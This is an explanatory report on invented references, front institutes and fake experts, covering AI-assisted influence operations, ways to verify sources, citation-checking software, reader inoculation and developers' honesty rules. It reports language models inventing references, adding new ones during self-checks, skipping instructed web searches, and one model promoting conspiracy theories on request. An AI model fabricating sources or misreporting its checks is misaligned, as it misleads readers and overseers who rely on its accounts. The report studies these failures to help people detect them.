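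OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere online. One article, on migration, came from a US think tank but appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The site also listed at least three current or former experts from another US think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

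In a statement The Jerusalem Post printed, the institute said it operates in Israel, publishes original research and fully credits its sources. OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute, but couldn't establish how they were connected to the users in Russia.

The operation's social media posts typically got few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed it at the lower end of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread.

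On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation that spread further and an Iranian one that relied on invented journalists. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian group ran the "Social Research Center". The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators appear to have controlled it through an invented person called "Mia Clark", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

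The centre's staff were real people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what it published was their own original research. Someone who checked those publications might have found nothing wrong, because the deception was about who ran the centre.

The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, so people noticed them, but it is unclear how many believed them or whether the centre's name helped the claims spread.

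Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. Some evidence of impact is weaker because it comes from the operatives, who had reason to exaggerate when reporting to their bosses. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that operatives claimed in internal reports that one false story had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament.

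The Iranian group used seven fake journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under their names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, but nobody has published figures for how many people read the articles. The group also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

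OpenAI investigated several of the campaigns that the operators mentioned. NPR reports that the campaigns that got false stories into established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. An editor who accepts an article gives it the publication's audience as well as its name, so greater reach doesn't prove that readers found these stories more convincing.

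Language models played a fairly small part in all three operations. None of the articles on the Burke Institute's website came from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI thought the two later operations closely resembled complex operations from before modern AI. But OpenAI sees only how people use its own products, so the operators may have used other companies' models for more of the work.

### Experts whom nobody can find

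Fake experts with no known link to a government also appear in the press. Journalists often request comments through online services and receive answers by email, so they may quote someone they have never spoken to.

Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, investigated several cases in 2025. In one, many British outlets had quoted Barbara Santini, supposedly an Oxford-educated psychologist. Press Gazette couldn't confirm that she existed, and some outlets removed her comments. In another, *Wired*, *Business Insider* and other publications took down articles by Margaux Blanchard, a supposed freelance writer. Her *Wired* article, about couples who married inside video games, quoted a wedding officiant whom nobody could trace. An editor at another magazine had become suspicious when Blanchard pitched a story about a Colorado town he couldn't find.

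These investigations show that a fictitious person can get past several newsrooms, but they don't measure whether the invented credentials changed what readers believed. They also can't show how common such experts are, because reporters looked into people who already seemed suspicious.

### The lack of research on invented institutions

Researchers know much less about invented institutions than about invented references. Topaz and colleagues could look up 97 million references because references have standard parts and large databases to match them against. An institute's name is a few words in a sentence, and no register covers every think tank, agency and research centre. An organisation missing from a register may only be small or new, so checking whether it exists takes other methods. No comparable audit of institution names seems to exist.

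No experiment on human readers seems to have isolated the effect of an invented institution's name, and the bixonimania case reveals little about it. Asteria Horizon University doesn't appear in either abstract, in the chatbot answers that Smithsonian magazine quotes or in the *Cureus* reference, so the disease might have spread just as far if the papers had named no university.

Real cases also give a biased picture of how well false institutions work, because a front institute that nobody has exposed would still look like an ordinary source. The public knows about bixonimania because its inventors revealed it, and about the front institutes because OpenAI caught people promoting or running them.

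## Checking whether a cited work, institution or expert is real

OpenAI could expose the front institutes partly because it could see what their operators did with ChatGPT. Everyone else has to rely on public records. These records are good for references, and anyone with a web browser can identify most invented ones in a few minutes. Checking whether a real source supports a claim takes longer, and records of institutions and experts are less orderly than those of published papers.

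### Five steps for a reference

The steps run from quick to slow, so that most fabricated references drop out before anybody has to read anything.

1. Resolve the identifier. Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page for the article. This step catches codes that lead nowhere and codes that belong to another work. It fails when people notice only that the link opens.
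2. Match the title, authors, year and venue in an index, such as PubMed, OpenAlex or Crossref (where publishers register DOIs). All four details have to belong to the same record. This catches works that nobody has recorded and real works with wrong details. It can fail in both directions, because indexes lack many books, reports and theses, and some contain entries for works that never existed.
3. Find the work itself, or at least the publisher's own page for it. If the reference gives page numbers, the journal's table of contents shows which article is on those pages. This catches invented works that have an index entry. It fails mostly on old or print-only works, which may be real but hard to get.
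4. Read the passage that the citation relies on, and look for a retraction notice. This catches documents that exist but are worthless as evidence, such as the bixonimania preprints. It fails if the reader stops at the abstract. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) points out that abstracts often omit experimental conditions, numerical results and limitations.
5. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, with the same finding, about the same people or things, stated as strongly. This catches unsupported citations. It fails when the cited work is only repeating someone else. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *RefVerifier*, recount how one unfounded claim about muscle damage spread through a network of 242 papers that cited each other without any underlying data.

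A working link is especially misleading. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 fabricated references that GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. In 33 of them, part of the problem was a valid identifier that belonged to an unrelated paper. For example, a reference to "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" linked to a real paper with a different title and different authors. A reviewer who clicked the link and glanced at the page could easily have been satisfied. (Others needed no clicking at all. One listed its author as "Firstname Lastname".)

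A work with a dead or wrong identifier may well be real, so the next step is to search for its title. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a study by Rao and Callison-Burch, covering 931 papers, in which the DOI was consistently the least accurate part of the reference.

Finding the title isn't enough either. Ansari counted 66 references as wholly invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identified 30 fabricated references, 13 of them wholly invented. The other 17 had a real title with false authors, venue or year, so a title search would have found a real paper for each. Under this report's definitions, many of those 17 are real works with wrong details.

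The third step matters because Google Scholar creates stub records for works it has found only in reference lists. In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn (2026) describe checking submissions to two computer science conferences whose programmes they chaired. Some invented works appeared on Google Scholar, but none of these seemed to have a PDF, and the papers citing them were AI-generated. One false reference was so plausible that the researcher named as its author had to check their own publication record to be sure.

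A model asked to check the references it wrote can leave invented ones in place or add new ones. Stringhini and Blackburn tried this kind of check with two leading models of early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had invented 3 of the 53 references in a survey article, and it corrected all but one of those. OpenAI's Codex 5.3 had invented 6 of 50 and still had 6 after its check, because it fixed one and invented another.

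### Institutions and experts

For an institution, the check has to combine several weak signs. Four are useful:

| Where to look | What it can expose | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Registers: the Research Organization Registry for universities and institutes, and national registers of companies and charities | A body with no formal existence | Small or new bodies may be missing, and registering a company is cheap |
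| The web domain: its registration date, and old copies of the site in the Internet Archive | A supposedly long-established institute whose site is a few months old | Anyone can buy an expired domain that has a history |
| Named staff: traces on sites that the institute doesn't control, such as a former employer's | Invented staff, and real people listed without their knowledge | A front can hire real people |
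| What others say: news reports, court records and funders' lists, leaving out the institute's own pages | A body that nobody else has dealt with | Other sites may be copying its press releases |

Anyone checking a source needs to look at the exact name at every stage, because a search for an invented "Digital Safety Institute" will probably bring up real organisations with similar names.

The International Burke Institute would have failed the third check, because some of the experts on its website had never heard of it, and an email to one of them would have revealed this. The Social Research Center in Latin America would have been much harder to catch because its staff were real. Checking it would have meant finding out who controlled and funded it, which public records often don't show.

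A reader can check an expert by looking for a staff page on the employer's own site and publications under that name at that institution, and by checking that the portrait isn't someone else's. A self-created profile proves little. An image search can expose a stolen photograph but not a computer-generated face, which has no earlier copies to find. The best check is to reach the person through the institution's published switchboard number, not the contact details supplied with the quotation. This also reveals when a quotation attributed to a real expert is invented.

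These checks are standard practice among journalists and investigators, but no study seems to have measured how often they catch a fictitious institution or cast doubt on a real one.

### The evidence for leaving the page

Every check on an institution involves leaving its website, a practice educators call *lateral reading*. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes SIFT, a common version for everyday use: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. Lateral reading is more necessary with chatbots because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes, the same assistant may make a claim, name the authority for it and describe the evidence, so a reader who stays in the conversation has nothing independent to compare them with.

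The idea of lateral reading comes from Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, who watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites (*Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, 2019). One task compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US children's doctors, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to see what others said about each organisation, and all of them judged the Academy more reliable. Historians and students tended to stay on the pages and study their layout, references and tone. Many historians were undecided, and most students preferred the breakaway group.

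This was a small study of people who differed in many ways besides their reading habits, so it doesn't show that teaching the habit would help. Later studies tested that. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg and colleagues, 2022) compared 271 high school students who had six lessons in lateral reading with 228 similar students who had ordinary lessons. The students taught lateral reading improved more at judging online sources. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning them at random, which leaves some room for other explanations.

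In two preregistered experiments with 5,387 participants, Folco Panizza and colleagues (2022) showed people posts about science and randomly assigned some of them to see a pop-up with fact-checkers' techniques. The pop-up led people to use the techniques more, but it improved their accuracy only when they didn't already know the source. That is encouraging for spotting invented institutes, since nobody already knows them. Paying people for correct answers also helped.

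However, Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2024) found in five experiments that people who searched online to evaluate false news articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. Whether searching helps probably depends on what people search for and which results they trust. Searching for "bixonimania" in 2024 would have found pages that repeated the claim, while searching for its supposed university would have found almost nothing.

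### How an automated checker works

A person can check one suspicious reference, but a conference may receive hundreds of thousands. Software does the first three steps at that scale, and CiteAudit is a good example because its developers describe every stage. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, divide the work among several programs, most of them built on one language model, Qwen3-VL:

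1. An extractor finds the reference list in a PDF and splits each entry into title, authors, web address and venue.
2. A memory looks for a similar reference among those already verified. It converts each reference into a list of numbers and compares them. If the similarity exceeds 0.92 (where 1 is identical), it accepts the reference at once.
3. A web search collects the full text of the top five results, and a judge compares them with the reference.
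4. If they don't match, another program looks for the official record in scholarly databases such as Google Scholar, and the judge compares again. A reference that fails here gets a flag.

A forgery that changes one word of a verified title could be similar enough to pass the second stage without a search, although none did in the main tests.

The written rule for the judge is very strict:

S = I(title matches) × I(authors match) × I(address matches) × I(venue matches)

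Each I is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, so a single difference makes S zero and the reference is labelled "fake". But the judge can't really be applying this rule, because when the researchers replaced it with a program that did, the checker flagged about half of all genuine references. Real reference lists are full of abbreviations, typing errors and formatting differences, and the language model helps by accepting them. Without the database stage, the system caught only 68% of forgeries.

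Yuan and colleagues ran a controlled test on 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 forgeries, which they made by altering real references or inventing details. They also ran a field test on 2,889 genuine references and 467 false ones from actual papers.

| Checker | Forgeries caught, controlled | Genuine flagged, controlled | Forgeries caught, field | Genuine flagged, field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 100% | 4.7% | 100% | 3.5% |
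| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.8% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |

CiteAudit caught every forgery in both tests, though the team that designed it also assembled the tests.

GPT-5.2 had the strangest results, flagging none of the 3,586 genuine references in the controlled test but almost half of those in the field. One likely reason is that the controlled references came from official database entries, while those in the field included any errors their authors had made. This can't fully explain the difference, because Claude showed the opposite pattern. The researchers found that the commercial models didn't reliably search the web even when told to. A model that doesn't search is guessing from memory, and its results may depend on small details of the set-up.

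These were late-2025 models, and newer ones do better in a similar test. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) tested chatbots on structured reference lists. GPT-5.5 caught 96.7% of the false references and flagged 5.9% of the genuine ones. Claude 4.7 Opus caught 86.9% and flagged 2.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 46.3% and flagged 2.5%.

### How many flags are right

Genuine references vastly outnumber fabricated ones, so even a false alarm rate of 4.7% can make most flags wrong. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 references are fabricated and CiteAudit performs as it did in the controlled test. It would catch all 100, but it would also flag about 461 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only about 18% of the 561 flags would be right.

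The general formula is

share of flags that are right = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of references that are fabricated, r is the share of those that the checker catches, and f is the false alarm rate. The checker stays the same in every row of this table, and only p changes:

| Fabricated references per 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
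| 4,108 (as in the controlled test) | 4,108 | 274 | 94% |
| 100 | 100 | 461 | 18% |
| 39 (the estimate for arXiv in 2025) | 39 | 464 | 8% |

A journal editor can therefore find that most of a tool's flags are wrong, even though its developer truthfully reported that 94% were correct. Even with CiteAudit's lower false alarm rate in the field test, only about 23% of flags would be correct if 1% of references were fabricated.

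Tay checked 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two academic search tools that cite only papers they have retrieved. The checking service flagged 7 as particularly suspicious, but all 7 were real. The tools had apparently invented none of the 100, so any flag would have been a false alarm. Stringhini and Blackburn's own checker, Hallucinator, did much better on 50 NeurIPS papers in which GPTZero had already found fabrications. Of the 172 references it flagged, 107 (62%) were fake. That share would be lower for an ordinary batch of papers, which would contain fewer fabrications.

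If each genuine reference has a 4.7% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a paper with 40 genuine references has about an 85% chance of getting at least one flag. An editor who rejected every flagged paper would therefore reject most honest papers with that many references.

Someone therefore has to check each flag before the author faces any consequences. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) recommends manual review instead of automatic rejection, and Li and colleagues add that an error in a reference is not evidence of deliberate misconduct. The checker still saves time, because at three minutes per reference, reviewing 561 flags takes 28 hours, while checking all 10,000 references by hand would take 500 hours.

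The reviewer should have access to the full text and know the field well enough to recognise an unindexed report or a translated title. It also helps to ask the author for a copy, because someone who has read a real work can usually produce it. A reviewer who has just dismissed four false alarms may dismiss the fifth flag without checking it. People already tend to ignore suspicious references. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 44.4% chose a response that amounted to doing nothing about one.

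Most checkers search the same few databases, so a real report that one can't find will often be missing for another as well. Running a second checker on the flagged references would reduce 461 false alarms to about 21 if its mistakes were independent of the first's, but this overlap is likely to make the reduction smaller.

GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms in 3,586 references, but its true false-alarm rate may not be zero. If something happens zero times in n trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). Here that limit is 0.084%, or at most about 8 false alarms among 9,900 references. If it also caught 91 forgeries, at least 92% of its flags would be right.

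The rule holds only for references drawn from the same kind of collection and checked in the same way, so zero false alarms in a clean sample is very little evidence about the references a journal receives. In the field test, GPT-5.2's false alarm rate was 47.8%. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 4,730 of the 9,900 genuine references and catch 78 fabricated ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

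### Why checkers disagree

Independent tests of citation checkers are rare, and the main one produced much worse results than the developers' own tests. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 problematic.

| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
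|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

In the independent test, Hallucinator flagged 39% of the genuine references, compared with about 2.6% in its developers' own test on the NeurIPS papers. The exact rates are unreliable because the independent test used a small sample, and 26 of its 33 problematic references came from a single document. But a gap this wide suggests that a checker tuned on one field's papers can do badly on another's. It's best to test a checker first on a hundred or so references from the field where it will be used, all known to be genuine.

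Hallucinator raised 65 false alarms on the NeurIPS papers. In 32 cases it had misread the PDF, for example by running the journal's name into the title. In 23 the authors' names didn't match, often because the index listed a book's editor or a company where the reference listed people. The other 10 works were missing from all the sources it searched. It can't search Google Scholar, the most complete index.

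Misread PDFs can ruin an entire study. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, reported that 17% of 5,514 references in recent surveys of AI research were "phantoms" that led to no known work. But the paper's own breakdown attributes 78.5% of the phantoms to garbled text and only 5.1% to likely invention, which is about 0.9% of all the references. Some of the supposedly invented DOIs were real ones that the software had cut short. The paper now has the title *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

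Authors and publishers can avoid many false alarms by giving the checker the original reference file instead of a PDF. CiteTracer, a checker built by Li and colleagues, flagged 3.3% of genuine references as false when given the original files and 6.8% when given PDFs of the same references.

Tools also disagree because they look for different errors. CiteAudit treats a real paper with a wrong year as fake. *Phantom References* (2026), by RefChecker's developers Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, counts only works that don't exist and works with substantially wrong authors, and deliberately ignores differences in year or venue. Their check costs about four cents per paper. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for such tools, includes 14 types of error, 4 of which concern works that exist. Its analysis shows that the ranking of checkers depends on whether those 4 count. Someone who wants to find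 invented works could therefore choose the wrong tool by relying on a ranking that mostly rewards spotting wrong venues.

CiteTracer has a third verdict, "potential", for references that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts, such as when an author is listed as Kate in one place and Katherine in another, or when no index records the page numbers. CiteTracer assigned all of these references to "potential", while GPT-5.5, given the same three options, called 64% of them false.

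On 957 references that conference organisers had already rejected as fabricated, CiteTracer called 929 false and 28 doubtful, and accepted none. That is a strong result for catching fabrications, but the set contained no genuine references, so it can't show how often CiteTracer would raise false alarms in the field. A person still needs to review the results, and the "doubtful" verdict marks the cases the software couldn't settle.

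### Judging whether a real source supports the claim

All these checkers stop at the third step, so a reference that passes them can still be an unsupported citation. These are common in machine-generated answers. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models. Even GPT-4o with web search left about 30% of individual statements unsupported.

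Later research tools do better, but the results depend on the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two benchmarks for systems that search the web and write reports. On one, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On the other, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

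Software that checks whether a cited work supports a claim has to find the full text, locate the right passage and judge it, and it can fail at each step. RefVerifier is useful because Mocan and colleagues, who built it, measured these failures separately.

In one test, software found the full text of only 57.6% of 992 references. The rate was 86% in computer science and physics but 35% in biomedicine, where many articles are behind paywalls. About 7% of the files it downloaded were the wrong paper. More than half of the references it couldn't retrieve had no free copy anywhere, so a reader with a university library account can check many citations that the software can't.

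The system ranked the relevant passage among its top three choices 98% of the time when given an abstract, and 68% of the time when given a whole paper. Its verdicts on 100 biomedical citations were correct 72% to 73% of the time when the researchers supplied the right passages, but only 59% to 64% of the time when it relied on passages that its earlier stages had found.

Whether a source supports a citation depends partly on how support is defined. RefVerifier can answer "supported", "partially supported", "not supported" or "not enough information", but the four public test sets have no "partially supported" category. Its accuracy ranges from 66% to 91% if that answer is counted as "supported", but from 32% to 65% if it is counted as "not enough information". Much of the difficulty is deciding how much overstatement makes a citation wrong, and people disagree about that too.

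In a complete test on eight manuscripts, RefVerifier agreed with a human annotator on 71% of 145 citations. The annotator seems to have judged 118 of them supported, and if so, a program that approved every citation would have scored 81%. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when most citations are sound. Most of RefVerifier's disagreements were on the cautious side, with 25 supported citations marked as only partially supported. An editor could tolerate that, but would also need to know how many of the unsupported citations it caught, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

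Results on a related task are no better. *Peerify* (2026) tests whether models can judge reviewers' claims about a paper when given the paper. The measure, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones. The best model configuration scored between 0.45 and 0.50 on the questions that the paper could settle. The models tested were mostly small, so the strongest current models may well do better.

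Models are much better at extracting specific facts. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes another study in which GPT-4 Turbo answered eight set questions about journal articles with 86% to 98% accuracy. This suggests that software could find the paper and point to the likely passage, and a person could then read the passage and decide whether it supports the claim. RefVerifier took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript to do the software's part.

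## Reducing the effect on readers and models

Most readers won't check a source. Educators can warn readers before they see an invented one, and the organisations that build AI tools, train models or publish papers can stop some invented sources from reaching readers.

### Warning readers in advance

Psychologists call teaching people how a misleading argument works before they see it *inoculation*. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested a warning about "fake experts", people who seem to be experts but have no relevant expertise. Their example was the Oregon Petition, which claims that more than 31,000 people with science degrees reject human-caused global warming. Anyone with a bachelor's degree in science could sign it, and over 99% of the signatories have no expertise in climate science.

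Half of the 392 American participants first read a short text about a cigarette advertisement that boasted of the approval of 20,679 physicians. The text explained the trick and compared it with tactics in the climate debate, but didn't mention the petition. Half of each group then read the petition. Everyone estimated how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming:

| Average estimate | Didn't read the petition | Read the petition |
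|---|---|---|
| No warning | 54.5% | 44.5% |
| Warning | 50.4% | 51.6% |

The petition lowered the estimate by 10 points without the warning and made almost no difference with it, but the difference between the two effects narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.069). Among people who read the petition, the warning raised the estimate by about 7 points (Cohen's d of roughly 0.24), and the margin of error just includes zero. The result is clearer for strong supporters of free markets. The petition swayed them most, and the warning removed that effect.

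A warning about fake experts could also make people distrust real ones. Cook and colleagues found no significant change in trust in climate scientists, but a small loss of trust is still possible. Among people who read the petition, trust was slightly lower with the warning (3.02 against 3.12), a difference close to significance. There was less sign of this in their other experiment, which warned people about news articles that give dissenting scientists equal space. Trust in the dissenters fell from 3.38 to 3.20, while trust in climate scientists stayed almost the same (3.26 and 3.28).

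*Does protection come at a cost?* (2025) concluded that inoculation is unlikely to have side effects but may be less effective than researchers had assumed. It worked better on headlines that used more misleading techniques. It will probably help less with invented references, because a sober paragraph with one false citation may contain no other warning sign.

A warning can also target the AI instead of the expert. In an experiment reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, an advance warning lowered trust in AI-generated information, with a Cohen's d of about 0.4 if the six groups were equal in size. Adding a correction afterwards increased the effect to about 0.7. But the experiment measured general trust, so it doesn't show whether people got better at telling false answers from accurate ones.

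The protection fades over time. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, it lasts at least a week, or three months or more with short reminders. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* includes an experiment in which people saw a misleading petition 0, 10 or 30 days after a written warning. The researchers expected the warning to still work after 10 days but not after 30.

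Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* reports that in the last of the five studies, which used videos, a reminder designed to refresh people's memory preserved the whole inoculation effect for 30 days, while showing the original video again preserved about 86%. In one of the five studies, up to 60% of participants had dropped out by then, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested. Most of the studies covered by the meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* didn't track whether the effect faded over time.

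Cook's warning teaches people to check whether someone has the right expertise. That check won't expose an invented professor, because a model can give her whatever credentials suit the argument. Readers would have to check whether she exists, using sources outside the text. No trial seems to have tested a warning that teaches them to do this.

### Letting code write the references

A company that builds a research tool can prevent most fabricated references by not letting the model write them. Tay describes a typical design:

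1. The tool searches an index of papers and labels each record it retrieves R1, R2 and so on.
2. The model drafts an answer and puts these labels where the citations should go.
3. A script checks that every label belongs to a retrieved record. If one doesn't, the model has to try again.
4. The script replaces the labels with references copied from the records.

A model may not follow an instruction not to invent references, but the script in the third step runs every time. Tay cites a 2024 study by Aljamaan and colleagues in which Elicit and SciSpace, two tools that search for papers, produced essentially no fabricated references. He also cites a master's thesis that reached the same conclusion. He considers this evidence thin and dated, though his own check of 100 references from two other tools gave a similar result.

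The main drawback is that the tool can't cite anything missing from its index, which excludes many books and reports. The index may also contain a false record, and the model may misdescribe a real paper or attach the label R1 to information from R2. A script that checks only labels would also miss an unlabeled mention of "a Digital Safety Institute survey".

### Showing the passage beside the claim

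A product can help readers catch misdescribed papers by showing them the passage that supposedly supports a claim. Of 203 people surveyed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), 63% had struggled to find the supporting passage in a cited source, and 40% had trouble accessing the source.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested whether seeing passages from a source helps people judge answers more accurately. They asked 162 people to judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

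| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows are not in the paper but follow from the two above them. Catching a wrong answer increases the share of correct judgements and reduces the share of accepted answers. With 30% of answers wrong, this gives

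share of wrong answers caught = 0.5 + (share judged correctly − share accepted) / 0.6

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw an explanation missed more than half of the errors, and when Irons and colleagues analyzed the wrong answers separately, this group did significantly worse than the other two. It also trusted the AI more.

The comparison put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, even wrong ones, although it sometimes objected anyway. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer. An AI that actually checked answers might have done much better.

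People who saw passages also rejected more of the right answers. If only 5 answers in 100 were wrong and people behaved the same way, those who saw passages would catch 4 of the 5 errors but reject about 15 of the 95 right answers. They would probably become less suspicious of a more reliable system, but nobody has measured by how much. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people were most accurate when they had the full text. A product should therefore show the passage and link to the whole document.

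Irons and colleagues also excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the supporting material, who are the readers that matter most. *Show me the evidence* (2026) suggests that better placement can increase checking. When the documents were in the same window as the claim, about two thirds of participants opened all of them, and almost everyone opened at least one for each claim. People in the earlier chatbot experiments checked only 10% to 26% of cited answers, but participants in the 2026 study had fact-checking as their task.

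In that study, people successfully evaluated the AI's output with every kind of explanation. The two results are compatible because participants who saw explanations in Irons's experiment couldn't open the article. An explanation may do less harm when the evidence is next to it.

The order of the evidence also matters. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people who could reveal ranked sentences one at a time verified claims successfully 94% of the time and read 2.5 sentences on average, compared with 74% and 3.9 sentences for people who got a preselected set.

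No display of this kind would have exposed the invented eyelid disease bixonimania, because the passage in the preprint did support the claim.

### Declining to answer

If a search finds no source, the product can say so instead of answering. Suppose a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, and giving no answer does neither. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above

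k / (k + 1)

For a casual question, k might be 1 and the threshold 50%, while for a drug dose they might be 9 and 90%. Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined effectively set k to zero, which makes every guess worthwhile.

Declining to answer makes a product less useful. MediPhi, the medical model that accepted no false statements, did so by refusing almost everything. Declining also does nothing when the search finds a false source.

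### What developers tell their models

Product design can't stop someone from asking a model to invent a study. Whether the model complies depends on how its developer has trained it. Two large developers have published the rules they want their models to follow.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells models to make sure factual claims are correct. A model that isn't confident should look for more information, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. It should also leave out uncertain details that aren't essential, which for references would mean omitting a page number it can't recall.

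Honesty is a default in this document, and an explicit instruction can override it. In one example of acceptable behaviour, a user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article, and the model supplies a false unemployment rate attributed to the Ministry of Finance. OpenAI reasons that the user doesn't expect the truth, but someone who later sees the figure without the article might. The rules also let models write persuasive arguments for almost any position. OpenAI relies partly on its usage policies to deal with people who use the results to mislead others, and it can act against their accounts.

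Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) forbids Claude from creating false impressions, including through "technically true statements" and selective emphasis. This would rule out both invented studies and paltering when Claude speaks for itself. But a persuasive essay written on request doesn't count as lying, because Claude and the user both know it may not express Claude's views. Whether Claude should help a user deceive someone else is a question of harm rather than honesty. Companies that build products on Claude may give it a different name and personality, but they may not instruct it to give users false information that could deceive them.

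Anthropic's written rules are stricter than OpenAI's about deceiving the person in the conversation. But in experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 effectively promoted conspiracy theories when told to, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them or refused. It isn't clear how much the January constitution had shaped that Claude model, and OpenAI also has fixed limits on manipulation that may explain GPT-5.2's behaviour. Still, a developer's written rules are weak evidence of what its models will do.

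Direct tests of compliance are better evidence, but they are broad. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Model Spec, an average of fewer than three prompts per part. The prompts represent ordinary requests, not attempts to trick the model. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking, which had the highest score, also graded the answers, including its own.

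*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, checked 16 models against their developers' published rules. Anthropic's models did best, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84%. Those models are now old, and the audit used language models as judges.

Averages like these can hide the kinds of request on which models do worse. Anthropic generated more than 300,000 scenarios that require a model to weigh one value against another, and found that violations of the written rules were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where models disagreed strongly. A request for a persuasive article "with statistics" could be such a case, because helpfulness and accuracy may conflict. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* adds that users may not notice some violations. An invented reference that nobody looks up is one example.

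No published test seems to score invented sources separately. A researcher could easily build one by asking a model for persuasive text with no permission to invent, with permission, and with a statement that real readers will believe the text, then counting the references that don't exist in each case.

Rules would help most where many people use the same few models, and less against someone who runs an open-weight model and can retrain it. An instruction in the prompt to be truthful also works only if whoever writes the prompt wants to include it.

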